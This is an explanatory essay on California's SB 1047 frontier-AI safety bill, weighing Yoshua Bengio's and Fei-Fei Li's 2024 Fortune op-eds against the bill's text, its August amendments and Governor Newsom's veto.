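# Yoshua Bengio's 2024 Fortune op-ed defending California's SB 1047

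## What SB 1047 would have required, and who stood where by August 2024

SB 1047 (the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act) was a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on companies that train the most expensive AI models. It was meant to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or bringing down a power grid. AI researchers disagreed publicly about the bill. Both houses of the state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

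Two of them published opposing op-eds in Fortune. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose admirers call her the "Godmother of AI", opposed the bill on 6 August in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024). Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, replied on 15 August with *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024). The office of State Senator Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who authored the bill, facilitated Bengio's op-ed, according to a note under the piece.

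Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times, so it is easy to test an argument against the wrong version. LegiScan's version list (2024) shows that the 3 July version was current until 19 August. Each op-ed appeared between those dates, so the 3 July version is the one to test it against.

### How the bill reached its July form

Wiener announced the idea in September 2023 with a placeholder bill, SB 294, and introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The heavier rewriting came in June in the lower house, where the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained what it changed and why in *SB 1047* (2024).

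One of those changes made the bill stricter after an opponent complained. The earlier draft let a developer avoid most of the duties by giving reasonable assurance, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that nobody can know this about a model that does not exist yet. The committee also found the exemption confusing and deleted it, so every developer of a model above the thresholds would have to meet all the duties. The committee also made outside audits compulsory.

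### Which models and which harms

LegiScan's copy of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) counted a model as a "covered model" if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, by the developer's reasonable estimate. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model, meaning that it trained the model further on new data, also became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning.

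In the summer of 2024, the bill would probably have covered no developer. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that no publicly disclosed model had passed the compute threshold, and the Assembly committee put the most advanced models at about a tenth of it. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same threshold to decide who had to report to the federal government. The European Union had set a comparable threshold ten times lower.

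From 2027, a new state regulator would have been able to raise or lower the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation. Because computing gets cheaper, a dangerous model might one day cost less than that to train and no longer be covered by the law. The committee recognized this problem and left it to future legislators.

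The rest of the bill depended on the term "critical harm". It covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model had supplied precise instructions. Harm on the same scale counted if a model caused it while acting with little human oversight and a person doing the same would have committed a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The term also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, a standard that a deepfake or a biased hiring tool would fall far short of.

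The bill excluded harms from information that people could get without a covered model, and harms from software to which the model did not materially contribute. An earlier draft excluded any harm that would not be significantly harder to cause without the AI. The committee narrowed that exclusion after noticing that it might cover stabbings by an autonomous robot, since the robot's maker could have stabbed people just as easily without it.

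### What a developer would have had to do

Developers would have had to do most of the work before training a model. The July text on LegiScan required them to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by "advanced persistent threats" (skilled, well-funded attackers). They also had to be able to shut the model down promptly and to write a safety and security protocol.

That protocol was the centre of the bill. In it, the developer had to specify tests and the results that would give "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor versions derived from it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the bill's definition, reasonable assurance did not mean full or even practical certainty. The developer had to describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and state when it would order a shutdown. Senior staff were responsible for compliance, and the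 state received a copy of the protocol. The bill left the developer to choose both the tests and the results that counted as passing.

Once the model existed, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, put reasonable safeguards in place, and ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that the model's actions could be traced to it. As worded, these duties applied before any use, including the developer's own. The outright prohibition was narrower, covering only commercial or public use, and release to others for such use, when an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer did not need official approval to release a model, but had to certify its compliance under penalty of perjury within 30 days afterwards.

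Each year, the developer would then have to review the protocol, reassess the safeguards, and issue a new certification signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. From 1 January 2028, it would also have to hire an independent auditor each year and send the report to the state. The developer would have to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run and alter the model), to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of them.

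### Shutdown, copies and modified versions

Critics called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch". It had alarmed developers of open-source models, because anyone can download the weights of these models, and no company can switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

The June rewrite dealt with this by redefining "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model, the covered model itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. A downloaded copy was therefore a derivative, and the shutdown duty no longer applied to it once it left the developer's control. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that runs a model rather than into the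 model itself.

The duties on cybersecurity and incident reports likewise covered only derivatives that the developer controlled. But the tests in the protocol had to cover derivatives no matter who controlled them, and the developer could not release a model if a derivative posed an unreasonable risk. So a company that published its weights had to judge beforehand what strangers might turn the model into with up to nearly a third of the computing used to train a model at the threshold.

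The committee doubted that anyone could do this. It cited leaked, perhaps unreliable, specifications that put the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. According to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The committee estimated these at about 200,000 tokens, roughly one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data. Its remedy was to let the regulator revise the fine-tuning threshold from 2027, which left the problem in place until then. The open-source objection was much stronger on fine-tuning than on the kill switch.

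### Enforcement, the regulator and CalCompute

Only the attorney general could sue over the safety duties. For violations from 2026 onwards, the July text on LegiScan allowed a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing cost just over $100 million, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. A developer could be penalized for failing to write a proper protocol even if no one was harmed. A court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or was an imminent threat to public safety.

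Employees could take concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, and their employer could not stop them or retaliate. This protection applied if an employee had reasonable cause to believe that any AI model, not just a covered one, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law. It also extended to contractors and unpaid safety advisers. The committee opened its analysis with a June 2024 letter in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for the freedom to warn the public.

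The new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed certifications, issued guidance, published anonymized incident reports, and charged fees to cover its costs. A five-member board would have supervised it, with one seat each for the open-source community, industry and academia, and two for appointees of the legislature.

Operators of large data centres would also have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, ask about its purpose, and be able to cut it off. The rule would have applied to clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, which at full capacity could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

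The bill also called for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would have supported research into safe AI and given startups and academics access to computing on a scale they could not afford. The cluster depended on money that the legislature had not yet appropriated.

### Why a state acted

Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), and Wiener did not expect it to. He told Fortune (2024) that California had often stepped in "to fill the void left by Congressional inaction". Bengio would have preferred federal rules too, but called Congress gridlocked.

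AI companies had made two sets of safety promises, neither of which carried a penalty for breaking it. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, told the White House that they would test their models before release with help from outside experts, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks defining the point at which a model's severe risks became intolerable. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

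Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the bill as writing these commitments into law. That description is fair for testing, security and written protocols, and the Seoul pledge not to deploy closely resembles the bill's ban on release. The perjury clause, the fines and the compulsory audits were new, and a company could have made the commitments sincerely and still objected to them.

### The sides by early August

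Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that by mid-July Wiener was comparing the dispute to the one between the Jets and the Sharks, the street gangs in *West Side Story*.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organisation Encode Justice sponsored the bill, which in Sacramento means that they promoted it and worked on it with its author. The Center for AI Safety had organised the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the bill's list of harms reflects that concern. In the statement that the Assembly committee printed, Wiener relied more on the example of the previous decade, when governments let new technology grow unchecked and dealt with the consequences later. CalCompute gave the coalition a second argument, about who gets to build AI.

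The opponents had less in common. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) had called an earlier version of the duties confusing and infeasible, and said the matter belonged to the federal government. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would stifle innovation and force small businesses to close, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #40* from the Center for AI Safety, which was on the other side of the debate. Because of the $100 million threshold, much of that objection does not apply to startups that train their own models. It applies more to startups that build on a large company's open weights and need the company to keep publishing them. Y Combinator, which funds and trains young startups, wanted the law to target people who misuse a model rather than its developers.

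Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, also objected to the bill's design. He wanted the law to regulate particular uses of AI, such as deepfake pornography, and thought regulating the underlying technology was a mistake. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, regarded the existential risks behind the bill as an illusion, so no amendment could have resolved his objection.

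Meta had the most direct stake because it published the weights of its leading models. In a letter to lawmakers quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill would endanger the open-source models startups rely on, add to a patchwork of regulation and "rely on standards that do not exist". The last complaint concerns the bill's provision for developers to choose their own tests, which Bengio praised as "not prescriptive". A developer would find out whether its tests were good enough when the attorney general or a court judged them.

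Li's op-ed on 6 August brought the academic side of the dispute to a wider public. The next day, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) sent Newsom and the leaders of both houses a letter supporting the bill, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*.

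## Fei-Fei Li's objections and Bengio's reply

Bengio reused much of that letter in his op-ed eight days later. In both he calls the bill a "bare minimum" and says that Congress is gridlocked and that California led the country on green energy and consumer privacy. He left out the specific dangers named in the letter, such as attacks on infrastructure and AI agents acting without human direction, and its praise for the bill's whistleblower protections. His main addition was a defence of the bill on open source, which the letter had not discussed and which was central to Li's case.

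Li agreed that AI needs legislation. She objected that this bill would hurt the people with the least money and computing power (academics, the public sector and "little tech") without addressing the harms that worried her most. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a founder of AI companies, also replied to her, in an open letter that addresses several of her points more directly than Bengio does.

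### Blame for other people's misuse

Li wrote that when someone misuses a model, the bill makes both that person and the model's original developer liable. She thought this unfair because developers, especially beginners, can't predict every use of their models.

Bengio replied that anyone who makes potentially dangerous products should expect safety rules, and gave cars, electrical appliances and houses as examples. That defends regulation in general, but Li was objecting to being held liable for what somebody else did. The August letter answered her better by pointing out that the bill did not make companies strictly liable, meaning liable for a catastrophe however careful they had been. Marcus added that developers would have to guard against only a few enormous harms, which is much easier than foreseeing every use, and that even for those harms the bill required only "reasonable safeguards".

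Under the July text, a developer would not have been in breach merely because someone misused its model. The attorney general would have had to show that the developer had failed in one of its own duties, for example by skipping tests or releasing a model despite an unreasonable risk. Li's description is therefore wrong as a general statement, but it is partly right. A developer that had failed in a duty could owe damages, including punitive damages, on top of the civil penalty, even if someone else had carried out the attack. The version on LegiScan also voided any contract term that shifted this liability onto a model's users. Open-source developers usually publish under licences that disclaim liability, but those disclaimers would not have protected them here.

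### Startups and the $100 million threshold

Li called the bill's threshold arbitrary and said the law would cover any model that either used heavy computing or cost $100 million to train. In fact a model had to meet both tests, so a startup that reached 10^26 operations for $40 million would not have been covered. Bengio answered that a law confined to models costing over $100 million would not hamper small companies. Marcus said a company able to afford such a training run is presumably worth billions and hardly "little tech".

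They are right about models trained from scratch. But the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. This hardly mattered in August 2024, because if 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the 3 × 10^25 operations that turned a fine-tuner into a developer would cost about $30 million. As computing got cheaper, though, a small company that heavily fine-tuned someone else's covered model could have had to meet all of a developer's duties.

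Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which all support open AI development, raised a broader version of this worry in a letter to Wiener on 8 August. They predicted that startups and universities would soon pass the computing threshold. The cost threshold largely resolves this worry for new models, since the regulator could not lower it.

As for arbitrariness, a model's training cost does not measure its danger, and Bengio did not claim that it did. He defended the $100 million threshold only as protection for small companies. A less arbitrary threshold would have to be based on what models can do, including those that are cheap to train, and a bill with that threshold might well have covered more startups.

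### Open source

Li argued that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community, which she credited with innovations ranging from GPS to the internet. If programmers fear that someone will delete the programs they download and build on, she wrote, they will be more hesitant to write code and collaborate.

The June rewrite had already limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control when Li published this, and Bengio pointed to that exception. The same limit applied to court orders, so a court could not have used the bill to make a developer delete a copy on someone else's computer. The drafting was slightly untidy because "controlled by a developer" qualified only derivatives, not the covered model itself. The final text, reproduced by the legislative tracking site LegiPlex, applied the phrase to both. But an unmodified copy already counted as a derivative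 in July, so Li's fear about downloaded programs had no basis in the version she was criticizing.

Bengio also argued that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, block a user, fix a flaw or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, pass them on and train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Taking down the download page does not remove existing copies. Bengio gave the example of an open-source model that, after its release, people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse images, although the developer's terms of use prohibited this.

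SB 1047 would not have prevented that case. No publicly disclosed model had passed the bill's computing threshold, and the images, though terrible, almost certainly fell outside its definition of critical harm. But the case shows that developers cannot control a released model through terms of use. Bengio concluded that a democratic process should weigh the risks and benefits of highly capable open models, rather than leaving the decision to the most reckless or overconfident company.

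A better open-source argument than Li's relies on the duty to test for what other people might later turn a model into, rather than on the kill switch. A cautious company might decide that it could not give reasonable assurance about this and keep its weights private. Everyone who would have built on those weights would then lose out, even though the bill imposed no direct requirements on them.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face made this case two days after Li's op-ed. They said developers would have to certify outcomes that were "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify", and asked the legislature to define "reasonable assurance", since the bill stated only what the term did not mean. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, also said in Stanford Law School's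 *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that developers who release their code find it essentially impossible to track what others change.

The word processor is a poor comparison, because a ransom note falls far short of a critical harm and the bill excluded harms from information that people could find elsewhere. But the difficulty with the tests is real. A developer can partly test for later misuse by fine-tuning its own model for harmful purposes before release and checking whether the result is dangerous. The July text suggested this approach, since it required the protocol to explain how the tests assessed later modifications. If the model stays harmless after a determined attempt, the company has some grounds for its assurance. But it cannot try every set of training data, and some outsiders might fine-tune the model with far more computing than the company used in its test. For some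 models, an honest developer would not have known whether it was complying, and the safest course would have been to keep the weights closed.

Bengio partly concedes this. He wrote that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, but he counted that in the bill's favour. His disagreement with Mozilla and its co-signers is therefore more about whether some models should be released than about whether the bill would discourage their release.

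Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who signed the August letter, is an unexpected ally for Bengio because he founded Creative Commons, which provides licences for sharing work freely, and once sat on the board of the Free Software Foundation. In The Economist, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024), Lessig argued that at some point the risk of misuse clearly outweighs what people can learn from model weights. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he compared open weights to a bomb that a company gives away and may have no way to defuse.

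*Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (Lessig, 2024), published on 30 August after further amendments to the bill, answered members of Congress who had repeated several of Li's objections. Lessig wrote that the bill created no liability merely because someone downstream misused a model, and that software developers should owe the same reasonable care as everyone else. He compared the shutdown capability to circuit breakers in an electrical grid. He suggested that companies might even prefer to build on a model with this capability, because they could be sued themselves if their product ran out of control.

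The circuit breaker comparison works for models on a developer's own servers but fails for downloaded weights, as Lessig's own remark about the bomb implies. He also claimed that the bill did nothing to "restrict access" to models, which goes too far. The bill prohibited release when an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and someone who believes that certain models are too dangerous to publish should want that prohibition.

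### A $150 million model in a university lab

Suppose that in 2026 a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model with just over 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A university lab downloads them and spends $5,000 fine-tuning the model for chemistry. At the company's prices, that buys about 3 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/9,000 of the bill's fine-tuning threshold.

Under the July text, the lab would not have needed a safety protocol, certification, audit or shutdown capability, because its version was a derivative. Ordinary negligence and criminal law would still have applied to it. The company could not shut down the lab's copy and would have had no duty to try.

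The company would have had all the other duties. Before training, it would have had to write a protocol with tests covering derivatives such as the lab's. Before release, it would have had to assess the model and put reasonable safeguards in place, and within 30 days of release, certify its compliance under penalty of perjury. From 2028, it would also have had to pay for annual audits.

If someone had then stolen the lab's version and used it to make a chemical weapon that killed many people, the attorney general would have had to ask whether the company's tests and safeguards had been adequate for this kind of fine-tuning. If they had been, the deaths alone would not have put the company in breach. If not, the company could have faced a civil penalty of up to $15 million for a first violation or $45 million for a repeat, plus damages, and it could not have used its licence to pass that liability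 to the lab.

The lab would itself have counted as a developer only if it spent about $45 million on fine-tuning. So the bill put almost no burden on small users, but it heavily burdened the company they relied on to publish the model.

### Academic research

Li predicted that the bill would be a "death knell" for academic AI. She wrote that students learn by studying open-weight models, and that universities already have far less data and computing power than the big companies. She acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but feared that better-funded universities would eventually exceed it.

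Bengio, himself a professor, does not answer these points. He could have cited CalCompute, the public computing cluster in the bill, which was meant to help with the shortage Li described. Li did not mention it either, although she called for more public investment in AI. Mozilla and its co-signers, who disliked much of the bill, praised CalCompute. The July text also let operators of large computing clusters give academic institutions free or discounted access. Neither provision would have guaranteed universities any computing time, because the legislature had not funded CalCompute and the free or discounted access was optional.

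Li was only partly right to fear that the law would one day cover universities. The bill's duties applied to a "person", which it defined as an individual, a company or another *nongovernmental* organisation. A public university such as Berkeley was therefore probably exempt, but Stanford, the private university where Li teaches, was not. If Stanford had spent over $100 million on computing for one model, it would have had the same duties as a company. That seems reasonable, because a model built at a university can be as dangerous as one built at a company.

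The indirect harm to academics is more plausible, because they would suffer if companies stopped publishing model weights. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that open-weight models speed up research, including safety research, and that his own group uses them. Other academics shared Li's concern. In *Open Letter*, 228 signatories, headed by the Berkeley computer scientists Stoica, Gonzalez and Zaharia, asked for a veto and warned that the bill would stifle open-source AI.

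### Bias and deepfakes

Li was most alarmed that the bill did not address bias or deepfakes. She was right about the omission, and Bengio does not mention it. The one concrete harm he describes, the abuse images, is closer to the harms Li lists than to those listed in the bill.

Lessig did reply to this objection when the members of Congress raised it. He wrote that rejecting the bill for this reason would be like rejecting a wildfire bill because it does not deal with floods. He noted that California legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, many of them aimed at these other risks. That seems a sufficient answer, unless the legislature had time or political will for only one AI law. Marcus made the reverse complaint, that Li had proposed nothing concrete to address mass casualties or large cyberattacks.

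### State or federal law

Bengio writes that, "like Dr. Li", he would prefer safety rules at the federal level, but Li had not explicitly stated that preference. She asked for "uniform and well-reasoned rules" and warned that the bill would affect the whole country, but she never mentioned Congress or federal legislation, and she offered to work with Wiener on a better law.

Besides the gridlock in Congress, Bengio cited constraints on federal agencies as a reason for California to act. According to the August letter, agencies would find it harder to extend old laws to AI because the Supreme Court had just ended *Chevron* deference, the doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Lessig added that Donald Trump had promised to remove the Biden administration's AI protections if elected, and that a state law would be a backstop.

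The letter's signatories also expected the bill to reach well beyond California. It applied to any developer doing business there, and they thought it absurd to suggest that large companies would leave the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid it. Li expected the bill to have a similar reach, but she feared the effects. Neither op-ed addresses what would happen if another state passed conflicting rules.

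### Who grades the homework

Bengio began his case for the bill by arguing that society does not let the makers of medicines, aircraft or food vouch for the safety of their own products, so it should not let AI companies do so either. According to the August letter, AI systems that could pose catastrophic risks faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers.

His argument about competition is stronger. A company that spends months testing a model can lose customers to a rival that skips the tests, even if both have signed the same voluntary promises. If the promises become law, the rival has to test too, and the careful company is no longer at a disadvantage. This argument holds even if the companies are sincere. Bengio told TIME that he doubted companies would solve these risks on their own while racing for market share. He also expected enforceable rules to increase public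 confidence in AI.

Bengio's two descriptions of the bill are in tension. He praises it because it "relies on model developers to make self-assessments of risk", but says a paragraph later that corporations must not "grade their own homework". The August letter has the same problem. It blames self-regulation for horrific results at Boeing, yet presents the bill as light-touch because developers would not need government permission. Drug companies, by contrast, need a regulator's approval before selling a new medicine.

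Under SB 1047, the developer would have chosen the tests, run them and decided whether it had passed. Audits, due from 2028, would have added only a limited outside check, because the developer would have hired the auditor. An earlier draft had the state accredit auditors, but the 3 July amendments deleted that plan. The bill required the auditor to examine the developer's compliance and internal controls, but not to test the model independently.

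Enforcement did more to resolve the tension. A false certification could be perjury, and the attorney general could sue over inadequate precautions before anyone was hurt. The bill also required the new regulator to propose jury instructions for considering how a developer's protocol compared with those of similar companies. Developers would still have assessed their own safety, but a court could have overruled them. Until the audits began, the state would have depended heavily on developers' own paperwork and on whistleblowers to know when to sue. Bengio's position is consistent if he objected to promises that nobody can enforce, but much less so if he meant that the bill gave AI the kind of independent safety check that medicines get.

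### The authors' interests

Fortune did not explain how Wiener's office had facilitated Bengio's op-ed. In any case, the op-ed is best read as part of the campaign for the bill, which Bengio had already joined openly by signing the August letter.

Li had a business connection to Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against SB 1047. She is a co-founder and the chief executive of World Labs, a startup that builds AI models of three-dimensional space, and the World Labs website lists the firm first among its investors. The firm's introduction to the podcast episode *Fei-Fei Li* (Li, Casado and Torenberg, 2025) also describes its partner Martin Casado as an early investor in World Labs. TIME reported the connection when it covered the August letter, but Li's op-ed does not mention it.

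The bill was unlikely to cover World Labs soon. The company raised $230 million in its initial funding round, according to The Decoder's *Startup founded by 'godmother of AI' aims to give machines true 3D*. It would have had to spend over 40 percent of that on computing for a single model to reach the bill's cost threshold.

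## From the August amendments to Newsom's veto

In his op-ed of 15 August, Bengio looked forward to "additional key amendments", and Wiener announced a large set of them the same day. The Assembly's appropriations committee approved the amended bill by 11 votes to 3, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, which reproduces the official history. The new text appeared on 19 August, and a last round of changes followed on 22 August.

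Wiener told KQED he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom, at a time when California had a massive budget deficit. He had also taken advice from academics, startups, safety groups and Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

### What the amendments changed

The most important change was to enforcement. Under the July text, the attorney general could seek a penalty from a developer for a poor safety protocol even if nobody had been hurt. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, that penalties would now apply only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

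KQED went too far in reporting that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), still allowed a penalty for a violation that injured one person, damaged property, or posed an imminent threat. It also let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction.

Even so, the change weakened Bengio's case by reducing the state's power to penalize developers before anyone was hurt. He had written that companies must not grade their own homework, and that power was the bill's best safeguard against it. Other amendments partly made up for the loss. Developers would have had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions for public safety and trade secrets, instead of sending them only to the state. The rules for auditors became binding, and annual audits would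 have started in 2026 instead of 2028.

Wiener also dropped the penalty of perjury. Developers would now send the attorney general a "statement of compliance", subject to existing law on false documents. He cut the planned Frontier Model Division and moved its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. The supervising board grew from five members to nine, with new seats for experts in weapons, infrastructure security and AI safety. These changes addressed industry complaints about criminal liability and bureaucracy more than anything in Li's op-ed.

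The amendments better addressed her complaint about blame for other people's misuse. The July text required "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk, which is a standard for the resulting model. The final text instead required developers to take "reasonable care", the usual test of conduct in negligence cases. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor would have been decisive. The amendments also made clear that a developer would be responsible only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. It would not be liable if an attacker could have done the same thing just as easily without the model.

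This was only a partial fix for open-source developers. They no longer had to give an assurance about what strangers might do with their weights, but they still could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and they still had to consider later modifications in their tests.

One amendment made the bill stricter. The July text excluded harms from publicly available information, and the amendment narrowed that exclusion to information an ordinary person could reasonably get. Calvin gave the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into instructions for a bioweapon. Those papers are public, but few people could do that work, so the harm would count.

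### The $10 million floor for fine-tuning

Li's worry about startups led to the clearest concession. Orrick's summary of 19 July still gave only a computing threshold for fine-tuning. Calvin then announced a cost threshold in an overview, and it first appeared in the bill's 19 August version, four days after Bengio's op-ed. From then on, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became a developer only if it passed the computing threshold and spent more than $10 million, an amount no agency could lower.

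Fine-tuning on that scale cost about $30 million, so the floor would have made no difference at first. It would have started to protect small companies once the price of computing had fallen by two-thirds.

The California Legislature's final text left a gap, however, because it put the same $10 million condition into the definition of a derivative. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than that. Under a literal reading, a university lab's copy of a $150 million model, fine-tuned for $5,000, was no longer a derivative. Yet cheap fine-tuning is the most likely way for a criminal to remove a model's safeguards. The legislature probably did not intend this gap, because the protocol still had to describe how the tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

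The amendments did less to address Li's other objections. Calvin said CalCompute would move to the University of California to support academic and open-source research, but it still had no funding. The amendments did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

### How positions moved

Anthropic came closest to changing sides. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) credits the company with a large part in the enforcement amendments. About a week after Wiener announced the amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" (quoted in techyes, *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*). Amodei added that Anthropic was not certain of this, and the company never formally endorsed the bill.

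OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent to Wiener the same week. The company argued that AI rules should come from the federal government, because a patchwork of state laws would be confusing, and that businesses might leave California to escape the bill. The argument about businesses leaving is weak, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. The argument for federal rules is more serious, but Congress had no comparable bill close to passing.

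Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training its own large models, supported the bill, though he called the decision a "tough call". He wrote that AI should be regulated like any other technology that puts the public at risk. Wiener told KQED that Musk's support fitted his long record of concern about AI safety.

In September, at least 113 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. They wrote in a personal capacity, and some disagreed with their employers. They said that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks and that companies could feasibly test for those risks. The letter is evidence against the claim that no developer could comply, because many of the signatories knew how their companies tested models. It is weaker evidence about open-weight models, because most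 of those companies did not release their frontier models that way.

The bill's most awkward opponents for Newsom were fellow Democrats in Congress. Eight of California's representatives, among them Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to the governor in mid-August. They repeated several of Li's objections, including that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. The bill's text was changing as they wrote, so some of their criticism was out of date almost at once. On 16 August Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and cited Li as an authority. Li's op-ed gave politicians an academic source for a position that the technology industry also held.

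### Two polls and their questions

Opinion polls on the bill conflicted. In July, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, found that 59 percent of Californians supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which was campaigning against the bill, found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against.

The two organisations had described the bill very differently. The institute told people that SB 1047 would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they had not taken appropriate precautions. The Chamber told them that the bill would create a new state agency to determine how AI models can be developed, that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for failing to carry out the orders of state bureaucrats, and that companies might leave California and take jobs with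 them.

The Chamber's question was misleading because the bill did not let an agency decide how to develop a model, and its thresholds exempted all but the best-funded startups. The institute's question was fairly accurate but included no costs or objections, so its result shows that people liked the bill's aims, not that they would have supported it after hearing the debate. Few people anywhere had followed the arguments about fine-tuning thresholds, so the same caution applies to the YouGov poll that Brice cites, in which nearly 80 percent of voters nationally supported the bill.

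### The final votes

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Seven Democrats voted against it and two Republicans voted for it. On 29 August the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 30 votes to 9. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May, before the national campaign against it.

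Other counts of the Assembly vote still circulate. Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9 on the evening of the vote, while Senator Scott Wiener's office gave 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The official history on BillSponsor matches the count in the journal.

The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes, more than the 27 needed for an override, but its Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed there. Lawmakers had until 30 November to override the veto and did not.

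### Newsom's reasons

On 29 September, Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, vetoed the bill because he objected to how it chose which models to regulate, but he accepted much of the argument for it. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. So he did not adopt OpenAI's argument that the matter belonged to the federal government, or share Yann LeCun's view that the risks were an illusion.

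Newsom thought that cost and computing power were the wrong criteria, and that the law should be based on a system's actual risks. Bengio had defended the $100 million threshold only as a way to spare small companies. A better defence is that a developer knows roughly what a model will cost before training it, whereas dangerous abilities show up only in tests afterwards. The Assembly's privacy committee had run into this problem in June, when it deleted an exemption for models that their developers expected to be harmless. Newsom presented cost and risk as alternatives, but SB 1047 used cost to decide who had to run tests, and the test results to decide whether a model was safe to release.

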